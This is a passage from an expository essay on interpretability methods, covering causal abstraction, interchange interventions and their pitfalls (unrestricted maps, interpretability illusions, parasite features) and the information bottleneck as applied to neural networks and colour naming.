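| Activation patching | Copy activations from one run of the network into another | Usually the same thing as an interchange intervention |
| Circuit analysis | Cut every connection outside a small circuit and check whether some behaviour survives | The high-level model has an input, an output and a switch for the cuts |
| Linear probing | Train a classifier to read a concept from the activations | The probe's directions suggest a subspace, which swaps can then test |
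| Sparse autoencoders | Rewrite activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once | An invertible change of description, but only approximately, because the reconstruction is never perfect |
| Steering | Add a vector to the activations to change the output | The high-level model describes the effects of the added vectors |

The common language makes these methods easier to compare, but they support very different conclusions. Suppose we erase information about dogs from a network's activations, and it starts to miscaption pictures of dogs. This can show that the network uses the information but not how, because the high-level model of the experiment has a variable for whether we erased the information, but none for whether there is a dog. Steering can push a network into states that no input produces. It might even work on a part of the network that has the same activations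 for every input, where a swap would change nothing. To find out whether a state plays the role of a particular concept, we need interchange interventions.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also starts from a high-level model and swaps activations between inputs. Where the model implies that a connection is irrelevant, scrubbing replaces its activations with those from a random input. Where the connection carries a high-level variable, the replacement comes from an input on which that variable has the same value. Scrubbing does this throughout the network, and performance should not suffer if the model is right. In hierarchical equality, scrubbing could replace the state for "x1 = x2" on two pentagons with the state from two squares, and the output should stay the same. An interchange intervention could instead use the state from a pentagon and a square, which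 should change the output. Scrubbing tests whether the high-level model leaves out anything the network needs, but not whether changing a variable has the predicted effect.

### Finding the inputs for which an interpretation works

An IIA of 78% could mean that a high-level model is slightly unreliable everywhere, or that it is right for some kinds of input and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to tell which. They keep only the inputs that the network handles correctly, and link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted output. They then look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to it, to guard against a group that works only by luck.

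In one experiment, they trained the language model GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between parts of the input and each is true half the time. They started with a deliberately crude high-level model whose only intermediate variable was the final answer, and DAS found a state with an IIA of about 78%. In most of the well-interpreted inputs, "A and B" was false, so the answer was C. This suggests the state held only C. If the rest of the network supplied "A and B" from the base input, a swap would fail only when C was false in the source input and the two inputs differed on "A and B". The expected IIA would then be 81%, close to the measured 78%.

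Li and colleagues added "A and B" to the high-level model, repeated the procedure, and found that A needed its own variable too. They concluded that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than "(A or C) and (B or C)". The two formulas agree on every input, so Quine's linguist could not tell them apart by asking questions.

They also studied Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a language model that read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by tracking the statement's position. Only 24% of input pairs had links, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one. On new inputs, IIA was 90% when they selected those positions and 98% when a classifier selected inputs using the model's internal features.

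High scores within a group can be misleading, however. Li and colleagues searched another model, Llama-3.1-8B, for a subspace that holds the language people speak in a city. IIA on new inputs was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. These swaps replace a language with itself, so the answer should stay the same, and the 98% shows only that the swap does no damage. The 2021 experiments avoided this problem by requiring swaps that change the predicted output. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages and does not represent language in general.

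### Statistical certificates

Measured IIA is also an estimate from a sample of swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how to attach a margin of error to it. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers. If they fix the number of swaps n in advance, the true IIA lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. Estimating IIA to within two percentage points with 95% confidence therefore takes about 4,600 swaps.

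Researchers often check results as they come in and stop testing when they look good, which makes this margin too small. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often someone checks. One kind relies on an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a proposed value of the IIA. If that value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so we can rule out any value against which the gambler does.

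Asiaee tested this on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, comparing it with simplified versions that kept only some of the 512 neurons in one hidden layer. The best version kept the 256 neurons whose activations varied most. When each of these neurons had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, this version agreed with the original network 99% of the time. The betting method needed 64 trials to certify at least 90% agreement, while a more conventional method needed 1,141. But when the chance was 50%, the same version agreed only 69% of the time, and no version reached 90%. An accuracy figure like 99% therefore means little unless we know which swaps it covers, just as the error of the vote total depended on how campaigners changed the votes.

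In a second experiment, GPT-2 small had to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Asiaee ran the model on corrupted prompts and restored the original activations in a few of its attention heads, the components that move information between words. Restoring 13 heads recovered 97% of the normal behaviour on average, and restoring only three recovered 96%. Both sets of heads received a certificate of at least 95%, so the certificate can't be used to choose between them as explanations. Asiaee acknowledges that the method deals only with sampling error, and that no number of swaps can show whether the chosen abstraction captures the network's causal structure.

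## Whether causal abstraction is empty when the mapping is unrestricted

Interchange intervention accuracy depends on the alignment map, the invertible function that re-expresses a network's internal state. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses a rotation, but the theory also allows nonlinear maps. A more flexible map can change which algorithm a network appears to run.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example based on hierarchical equality. One circuit computes the two comparisons, x1 = x2 and x3 = x4, before the final answer. Another circuit computes the first comparison and the final answer directly from the inputs, then copies the final answer to the output. In this second circuit, changing the result of the first comparison has no effect on the output.

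An invertible map nevertheless turns the second circuit into the first. We define a new variable that is true when the first comparison equals the final answer. This variable is true exactly when the second pair match. We can recover the final answer from it and the first comparison, so the new description loses no information. Changing the first comparison while holding the new variable fixed also changes the final answer, so the output changes just as it would in the first circuit.

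Philosophers faced the same difficulty in defining when a physical system runs a computation. An early proposal was that it does so if some mapping from its states to the computation's states makes the transitions agree. Critics replied with "triviality arguments" that such mappings are too easy to find. David Chalmers proposed the stricter condition that the system must divide into parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to make this condition precise, but they still have to decide which maps to allow.

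### Why any algorithm fits if any map is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow every invertible map, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. Their theorem covers interchange interventions, including chains of them, and has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images are countable.
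- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that this is true with probability 1 for transformers (the usual architecture of language models) with random weights, if we ignore rounding.
- Every output is reachable from every layer, because some pattern of activations in that layer leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to compute the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
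- The network solves the task.

The version of hierarchical equality with 81 possible inputs illustrates how the proof works. Suppose the algorithm has one intermediate variable, "x1 = x2", and we number the inputs from 1 to 81. The map re-expresses the activations for each input as two coordinates, both equal to the input's number. We can assign the first coordinate to "x1 = x2" because the number identifies the input, and the input determines whether x1 = x2.

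Swapping the first coordinate, with input 7 as the base and input 30 as the source, gives the pair (30, 7). No input produces this pair, so the map can send it to any unused pattern of activations. We choose one that the later layers turn into the output the algorithm would give after the swap. Doing this for all 6,480 mixed pairs gives an IIA of 100%. The same method works for infinitely many inputs. The mixed pairs are still countable, but uncountably many patterns lead to any given output, because a small enough change to the activations leaves the output the same.

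The map in this proof is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network contributes only a record of the input and a way to produce each output.

For networks that meet the other four assumptions, an algorithm is therefore an abstraction of a network exactly when the two give the same outputs. The internal test then adds nothing to a test of behaviour, and Quine's problem of rival translation manuals returns. With unrestricted maps, causal abstraction does not pass the failure test for any two systems that behave alike.

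### Experiments with untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. For the simplest, they left the neurons unchanged and searched for the best group of them. The second is linear, as in DAS. The third is a reversible network, a neural network whose input can always be recovered from its output.

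The first experiment used a small network trained on hierarchical equality. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that computes both comparisons was much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, but with reversible networks as maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. Whether the network still appears to store the comparisons separately by the third layer therefore depends on the choice of map. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights, where chance is about 50%.

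The algorithm that stores the first object's identity, which had already failed with DAS, stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. This does not contradict the theorem. Further experiments suggested that the layer did contain the first object's identity, but that the reversible network was too small to use it.

The second task was indirect object identification, or completing sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John with the right name. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training. With reversible networks as maps, the alignment was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm also aligned, less accurately, with fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters,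 which can't do the task.

The theorem does not cover models that fail the task, but its proof suggests why the alignment still works for them. A swap between two different inputs can put the network in a state that it never reaches otherwise. The map can be chosen so that this state leads to the right answer, whatever the network does without the swap.

Simpler maps could reach a high IIA later in training. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at around step 3,000. With an eight-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was near-perfect at every step, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only for the fully trained model. This is some evidence that training builds the variable into the network in a simple form, which leaves the map less to compute. Sutter and colleagues share this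 intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these may have partly learned the task.

### Limiting the map or testing it on new inputs

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which are too simple to hold the lookup table. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode each feature in a linear subspace of their activations. Evidence against the hypothesis as a general rule includes findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Sutter and colleagues call the problem the non-linear representation dilemma: we may miss variables that the network uses if we allow only linear maps, but we can find any variable we like if we allow all maps. They recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps where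 there is reason to think that the features of interest are linear.

We could instead weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers who trained probes to read variables from activations faced the same problem, because a powerful probe can learn the task itself. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise or how long a description it needs, among other solutions, but never agreed on one. This approach also assumes something about encoding, since we have to decide which maps count as simple. If a network stores days of the week in a circle, a measure that treats angles as complicated will make the network seem not to represent the days.

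A third option is to require that the map works on new inputs, which assumes nothing about encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard also think generalization and prediction are the best way to approach the question of which maps to allow. In an experiment on indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another. IIA was low, as we would expect if the map had memorised facts about particular names.

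But success on more examples of the same kind proves little, because the high scores for random networks also came from examples that were not used in training. I think the most convincing test would use inputs of a different kind and train the same type of map on an untrained network for comparison. If the two maps did equally well, their success would not be evidence that training the network had produced the variable.

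*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes three further safeguards: requiring the abstraction to be constructive, penalising maps that leave out real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. These make it harder, but not impossible, for a contrived map to pass.

### Many algorithms for one network

Even the most restrictive maps leave more than one answer to which algorithm a network implements. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every alternative. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm could compute this as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

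Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for exclusive or and matched their variables only with groups of whole neurons, without any rotation. They found 159 alignments with a perfect IIA, some for each algorithm. They also started from the network instead of the algorithm. They found 85 parts of the network that could each do the task alone, then interpreted the neurons in each part as logic gates. Each part had 536 consistent interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

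The median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Many of these alignments differ only in where they place an algorithm in the network, which may matter less than a difference in which algorithm the network runs.

This would not trouble some philosophers of science. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions from different starting points. If an engineer only wants to predict and control a network, any explanation that allows this may be good enough. Having several explanations is a bigger problem for theories of shared concepts, because a theory fails the uniqueness test if it matches a person's concept with many incompatible variables in the same network.

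Stricter criteria might rule out some of the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues point out that IIA tests less than the full theory of causal abstraction, which requires the high-level model to account for all of the low-level states. They suggest also requiring researchers to show why it is safe to ignore whatever an explanation omits. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of alternatives, which gives some hope that large models that do many things will have fewer. But they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones.

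### Swaps that work through idle directions

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that a swap can succeed without changing the variable the network uses. Their simplest example is a network that returns its input, x. It has three hidden units, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and outputs 2h2 + h3. The signal goes through h3, because h1 has no connection to the output and h2 is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

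Let the base be x = 1 and the source be x = 5. If we swap h3, the output changes from 1 to 5, as it should. If we instead swap along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap uses the difference in h1 between the two inputs to activate h2. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the result suggests that the network stores x in a direction it does not normally use.

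Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to find a direction inside an MLP layer that earlier research had found to contribute little to the task. Swapping along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, by 47% on average. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this part of the network have no effect on anything later. When they removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction was only 13.5%. When they ran the same test on a direction in the residual stream, the main channel between layers, the reduction fell only from 141% to 128%. A reduction of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

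In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, adding 2 to h3 and subtracting 1 from h2 leaves the output the same, so part of the h3 direction also has no effect. If we remove that part and repeat the swap, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. By this test even h3 would be an illusion, although it carries the signal. Wu and colleagues think such effects are ordinary facts about geometry, because inputs make activations vary in many directions, including some that later layers ignore.

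Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the genuine and illusory directions is artificial in the three-unit network, since rotating the hidden layer swaps their roles. They say a similar change of description in GPT-2 would have to mix separate components of the model.

The two groups also disagree about the strength of the evidence. The swap in the MLP layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in log-odds because several components often contribute to the same behaviour, and three with this much influence would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues reply that, by this measure, a fall in the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a reduction of about 50%. They also criticise a second experiment, on factual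 recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts.

Wu and colleagues show that the removal test is unreliable and that a DAS direction needs testing on new examples. Their reply assumes nothing about how networks encode information, but it depends on what we want to know. A direction that works shows how the network responds to swaps, which is not enough to establish which variables the network uses when nobody intervenes.

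Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a related problem that does not need a dormant direction. Suppose a language model chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. We can add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but affects nothing else, so the model behaves exactly as before. But a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb can link the two. Swapping in the value along this halfway direction from a sentence about a woman then pushes the verb towards the plural, as if the model followed a rule that women take plural verbs.

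They call this kind of spurious variable a parasite feature. Parasite features can occur in real models without the extra neuron, because these models often contain directions that separate inputs by properties irrelevant to the task. DAS found parasite features in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition when it used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Restricting the mapping to linear maps therefore rules out the lookup table but still allows some variables that the network does not use.

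### Inputs that always go together

A limited range of inputs can also hide a mistake. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, of which only the first affects the output. A high-level model that attributes the output to the second input passes the test for causal abstraction, but makes wrong predictions when the two inputs differ. Similarly, if dogs and grass always appeared together in our photo archive, a network that detected only grass would pass every swap test for detecting dogs. No restriction on the map would expose the mistake, because the two variables have the same value in every picture.

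One commenter replied that an explanation can be valid for a narrow range of inputs if it states the condition, in this case that the two inputs are equal. The post's author agreed that this would make the predictions correct, but not that the explanation would then describe the mechanism well. I agree with the author when the question is which concept a network has. "It detects dogs, provided that dogs and grass always go together" is equally true of a grass detector. We can only tell the two detectors apart with pictures that show dogs without grass or grass without dogs.

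### Which changes of description preserve an abstraction

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) work out which changes to the description of a network keep a good abstraction intact. They consider constructive abstractions in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. They proved that a change of description preserves every such abstraction exactly when it re-expresses each block invertibly by itself and then, at most, reorders the coordinates, provided we keep track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other change breaks at least one such abstraction, although it may leave others intact.

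Their example of a change that breaks an abstraction has two binary variables, each in its own block. We replace the first variable with one that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Setting the original first variable to 0 now means copying the second variable's current value into the new one, so the intervention no longer sets either variable to a fixed value. The map between the two circuits at the start of this section mixes variables in the same way. If the blocks are the first comparison and the final answer, the theorem does not allow us to redescribe the circuit as one that computes both comparisons.

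But the theorem does not determine which blocks to start with. Someone who started with the two comparisons as blocks could use the same theorem to reject the other description. To find the right blocks, Zaghw and colleagues rely on earlier proofs that certain learning methods can recover them, up to the order of the blocks and changes inside each one. Those proofs make assumptions about how the underlying factors produce the data. This reply therefore also depends on an assumption about encoding, although blocks can be nonlinear inside and so need not satisfy the linear representation hypothesis.

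If the assumption is true, the remaining freedom is fairly harmless. Two networks could use different coordinates inside a concept's block, and changing the concept could still have the same effect in both. Zaghw and colleagues tested this on a small scale with autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. They trained the autoencoders independently on synthetic data, fitted maps between corresponding blocks, and transferred edits from one autoencoder to another. The edits had approximately the intended effects.

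## The information bottleneck and the choice of what to preserve

In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes the high-level variables and then tests them. The information bottleneck instead constructs a variable from data, once someone has chosen a quantity it should help predict. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, motivate it with recordings of speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than the sound wave and keeps all the words, so it is an excellent compression for finding out what was said but a poor one for identifying the speaker.

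Rate distortion theory, an older theory of lossy compression, starts from a function that scores how bad it is to replace each signal with each compressed version. Tishby and colleagues point out that we rarely know the right function, and that choosing one arbitrarily makes the choice of which features to keep arbitrary too. They propose naming a second variable, such as the transcript or the speaker's identity for a speech recording, and keeping whatever helps to predict it.

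### The objective and the trade-off curve

Let X be the data, Y the relevance variable and T the compressed description. T depends only on X, perhaps with some randomness, so it can carry information about Y only by way of X. We choose an encoder q(t|x), the probability of giving the value t to the input x, that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the number of bits that T keeps about the data X, and the second is the number of bits that T provides about the relevance variable Y. The parameter β sets their relative weight, so one bit about Y offsets β bits about X.

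Suppose that in our photo archive X records the setting and whether there is grass, and we want to predict whether there is a dog. X has an entropy of 1.47 bits and provides 0.53 bits about dogs. All of this comes from the setting, because grass adds nothing once we know the setting. The best T therefore ignores the grass. It can record the setting exactly, which takes 1 bit, or save part of that bit by sometimes recording the wrong setting:

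| β | How often T records the wrong setting | Bits kept about X | Bits provided about dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.56 | half the time (a pure guess) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.81 | 10% | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 5.4% | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 2.72 | 1% | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| no upper limit | never | 1 | 0.53 |

If we plot the last column against the one before it, we get the trade-off curve. No encoder lies above this curve, whose slope at each point is 1/β. Here the first 0.53 bits about X give 0.32 bits about dogs, while the remaining 0.47 add only 0.21.

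### How to find the best encoder

Tishby and colleagues proved that the best encoder satisfies three equations:

q(t|x) = q(t) 2^(−β D(p(y|x) ‖ q(y|t))) / Z(x)

q(t) = Σ p(x) q(t|x), summing over x

q(y|t) = Σ p(x, y) q(t|x) / q(t), summing over x

In the first equation, D is the KL divergence in bits, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each input add up to 1. An input is likely to get the value t if t is common and gives nearly the same forecast of Y as the input does. The derivation produces the KL divergence as the measure of error, so it doesn't have to be chosen separately. The second and third equations calculate how common each value is and what forecast it gives.

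Each equation depends on the others, so we start with a guess and apply them in turn. Suppose β is 2 and our first T records the wrong setting 30% of the time. When T records "park", there is a dog 66% of the time, and when it records "studio", 34% of the time. The true probability of a dog in a park picture is 90%, which is closer to 66% than to 34%, so the first equation makes T more likely to record "park" for a park picture. Over successive rounds, the error falls to 26%, 21% and 17%, and it eventually settles at 5.4%.

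This procedure always converges, but Tishby and colleagues note that their proof does not guarantee a unique solution. Strouse and Schwab (2016) say in *The deterministic information bottleneck* that the starting point does not seem to matter in practice.

### The limit of large β

As β grows, losing any information about Y eventually outweighs any gain from compression. T must then keep all the information X has about Y, while keeping as little information about X as that allows. Statisticians call the result a minimal sufficient statistic. A statistic is a function of the data. It is sufficient for Y if I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), and minimal if we can compute it from every other sufficient statistic.

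We can construct one by merging two inputs exactly when they give the same forecast of Y. If we merged inputs with different forecasts, T could offer only an average of the two and would lose information. If we kept inputs with the same forecast apart, T would use extra bits without predicting Y any better. In the archive, a park picture with grass and one without both give a 90% chance of a dog, so they merge, and the minimal sufficient statistic is the setting. (Natural latents are minimal in a similar sense, as a later section explains.)

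*Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) connects the bottleneck with earlier work on finding relevant variables, including work by the philosopher Wesley Salmon.

Exact minimal sufficient statistics are of limited use with real data because two inputs seldom give exactly the same forecast, so there may be nothing to merge. According to *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017), exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for very special distributions. The bottleneck therefore allows approximate ones, in which T can be noisy and lose some of the information about Y.

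### Hard categories and perfect labels

It may seem odd that the best description of a photograph should sometimes record the wrong setting on purpose. This happens because the objective counts only the information that T carries about X, and noise reduces it. Strouse and Schwab replace I(X;T) with the entropy H(T), which measures what it takes to store T, and minimise

H(T) − β I(T;Y).

A T that records the wrong setting 10% of the time still takes 1 bit to store, so the errors save no space. The best encoder is now deterministic, meaning that it puts each input in exactly one category. In the archive, it puts every picture in the same category until β reaches 1.88 and then records the setting perfectly. The algorithm assigns each input x to the category t with the highest log q(t) − β D(p(y|x) ‖ q(y|t)). The log q(t) term favours categories that already have many members.

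Both versions have a problem when X determines Y, as it does when every picture has one correct label. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that the trade-off curve then consists of two straight lines. T can never hold more bits about Y than it holds about X, and a T that stores only part of the label reaches this limit, so the curve rises with a slope of 1. Once T stores the whole label, further bits about X add no information about Y, so the curve is flat.

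Since the slope is 1/β, the best description stores the label for every β above 1 and is empty for every β below 1, so varying β no longer traces the curve. Kolchinsky and colleagues fix this by squaring the compression term. In the notation used here, they minimise I(X;T)² − β I(T;Y), so each point on the rising part of the curve is the solution for a different β.

But the repair doesn't make the solutions meaningful. One point on the curve belongs to a T that copies the correct label half the time and otherwise returns a fixed value. Kolchinsky and colleagues contrast this with the compression we might hope for on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. That compression would merge border collies with golden retrievers before merging either with teapots. The labels contain no information about which classes are alike, so the objective doesn't favor that merger.

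They saw this effect when they trained a network to compress handwritten digits. At one setting of β it formed three clusters, one for 1, one for 7 and one for the other eight digits. Other runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently. The digits are about equally common, so any split that puts eight digits together and leaves the other two on their own scores about the same. This fails the uniqueness test even though every run had the same relevance variable. Nearly the same problems arise when the labels are almost certain. We could reduce them by choosing a relevance variable that reflects similarity, such as people's guesses about blurred photographs, because people would sometimes mistake a collie for a retriever but rarely for a teapot.

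### The dispute over compression in deep networks

If training turned every network into a good bottleneck, we could predict what a network keeps by knowing only its task. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed something close to this. They trained small networks to sort 4,096 input patterns into two classes and estimated mutual information by dividing each neuron's activation into 30 equal intervals, or bins. Information about the label rose quickly at first. Information about the input then fell for most of training. They attributed this fall to random fluctuations in the training procedure and believed it largely explained how deep networks avoid overfitting.

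In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe and colleagues (2018) reproduced the fall but found that it depended on the type of neuron. The original networks used the tanh function, which flattens out near −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, most activations end up in the two outermost bins, so a typical neuron carries only about 1 bit. Networks with ReLU neurons, whose activations have no upper limit, showed no such fall. Compression and good generalisation each occurred without the other in some networks. Removing the random fluctuations from training made little difference to compression.

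The measurements were also misleading. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that a tanh network without noise almost always gives different inputs different activations, even if the differences are minute. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the true I(X;T) is therefore 12 bits before, during and after training. The measured values changed because training moved the activations for inputs of the same class closer together, so more of them fell into the same bins. When Goldfeld and colleagues added noise inside the networks so that the true I(X;T) could change, it fell in some cases and always tracked this clustering.

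Recent work has not revived the original claim in its general form. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well each layer's input can be reconstructed from its output in nine image networks. Reconstruction usually got worse in deeper layers, but the best predictor of reconstruction quality was how much a layer has to shrink its input to fit its width. The difference between trained and random weights varied by architecture. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) studies how much a trained network's parameters, rather than its representations, depend on the particular examples in its training data.

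The best evidence for compression comes from language models. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) followed the OLMo2 models through training. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models first gained information about the text to come, then lost information about the text they had read. The 1-billion-parameter model also gained information about the text to come, but did not compress much afterwards. Across 47 models from several developers, the ratio of information about the output to information about the input had a correlation of 0.52 with benchmark performance.

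Conklin and colleagues got these figures by comparing the direction of each activation with a set of random directions, which is a softer form of binning. If Goldfeld and colleagues are right, such an estimate is better evidence of clustering than of lost information. We also can't tell from the correlation whether compression improves performance. Many networks do cluster their inputs in a way that suits the task, but we can't assume that a trained network has discarded everything the task doesn't require.

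### Keeping control instead of predictions

Even a perfect bottleneck may keep the wrong information for someone who wants to act, because it keeps whatever best predicts the target. If grass were the only feature available for predicting whether a picture contains a dog, the bottleneck would keep it, although pasting grass into a picture does not make a dog more likely.

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, replace the prediction term with a measure of control and minimise

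I(X;T) − β I_c(Y | do(T)).

Here I_c(Y | do(T)) is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y when we set T by intervention. T is only a description of X, so to set T to t we must set X to a value that fits t. Simoes and colleagues choose this value at random, with probabilities proportional to q(t|x), and average the effects on Y. This distribution resembles the intervention distribution that Beckers and colleagues use to average an abstraction's error. Grass would score zero for control over dogs, so the causal bottleneck would discard it.

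One experiment simulates four mutations in mice and their effect on body mass. Mutations 1 and 2 each add one unit of mass, but together they add four. Mutation 3 does nothing by itself but reduces the joint effect of the first two from four units to three. Mutation 4 never affects mass, but 70% of mice in the lighter strain and 30% in the heavier strain have it, so it helps predict mass.

Simoes and colleagues gave the algorithm the observed frequencies and set it to adjust for strain, but did not give it the rules that produce the mass. They had it look for a T with four values and as much control as possible. The right answer sorts the 16 combinations of mutations into four groups, according to whether they add zero, one, three or four units, and ignores mutation 4. The algorithm found this answer in 95% of runs, while the ordinary bottleneck failed on the same data.

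With maximum control and enough values, T merges two states of X exactly when setting X to either one gives the same probabilities for Y. Xia and Bareinboim's abstract invariance condition is similar but stricter, since it requires the same result in every context and not only the same overall probabilities. In the simple cholesterol model, T would separate people with high LDL and low HDL from everyone else.

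The causal bottleneck can therefore supply candidates for the variables that causal abstraction takes as given. However, it covers only one set of causes and one target, while Beckers and Halpern's definitions apply to a whole model. It also requires enough causal knowledge to work out the effects of interventions, such as knowing that one has to adjust for strain.

### Whose purposes decide the concept

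A mind with limited memory can't keep every detail it sees, so it has to keep what is useful. If concepts are what it keeps, we have reason to expect different minds to share them. Two agents that see the same things, need to predict the same quantity and have the same capacity face the same optimisation problem. When that problem has one solution, an efficient person and an efficient network should both reach it, even though one stores it in brain cells and the other as a list of numbers.

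We could also compare their concepts without an alignment map, because an encoder specifies which value each input gets. Simoes and colleagues treat two descriptions as equivalent if one is a relabelling of the other, and measure their difference by H(T₁|T₂) + H(T₂|T₁), which is zero when they are equivalent. Keeping the two terms separate also shows when one description determines the other but not the reverse. For example, if T₁ records which of 120 breeds a dog belongs to and T₂ records only "dog", H(T₂|T₁) is zero but H(T₁|T₂) is not.

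What T preserves depends on the relevance variable. If we want to predict grass instead of dogs, the same records from the archive give us a T that keeps information about the grass and discards the setting. We can't use the theory to determine which T a person has, because it doesn't specify what the person is trying to predict.

If we can choose the relevance variable Y after seeing someone's categories, any categories will count as optimal. We can let Y be the categorisation itself, and then storing it is optimal for every β above 1. For example, "photographs with an even number of green pixels" is an optimal concept for an agent that needs to predict whether the number of green pixels is even. An unrestricted choice of Y therefore makes the bottleneck trivial, just as an unrestricted map makes causal abstraction trivial.

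Defenders can reply that purposes are not arbitrary and that people share many of them. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) say in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* that the features of meaning found across the world's languages probably reflect shared cognitive, communicative and social structure. A language model learns to predict what people write, so it needs to track many of the things people care enough to write about.

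This is a good reason to expect some overlap, but the overlap has to be checked for each concept. Someone who meets a dog wants to know whether it will bite, but a network that learned only to name breeds could ignore bared teeth and still get every label right. To make the reply testable, researchers have to fix the relevance variable before they look at anyone's categories, then measure how close those categories come to the trade-off curve, as they have done for colour names.

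## Human and machine categories measured against the bottleneck limit

Researchers have tested the bottleneck most thoroughly on colour words, because the World Color Survey recorded names for the same 330 coloured chips in 110 languages of non-industrialised societies. Some languages have main words only for black, white and red, while others make many more distinctions. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) asked whether each language is still an efficient compression of the colours its speakers see.

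### Colour naming as a bottleneck problem

A speaker looks at a colour chip and says a word, and a listener tries to work out the colour. In bottleneck terms, the data are what the speaker has in mind (M), the compressed description is the word (W), and the relevance variable is the colour (U).

Perception is imprecise, so Zaslavsky and colleagues represent what the speaker has in mind as a bell-shaped distribution centred on the chip c:

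m_c(u) ∝ exp(−‖u − c‖² / 2σ²)

They measure distance in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space where the distance between two nearby colours reflects how different they look to people. They set σ to 8, a distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart.
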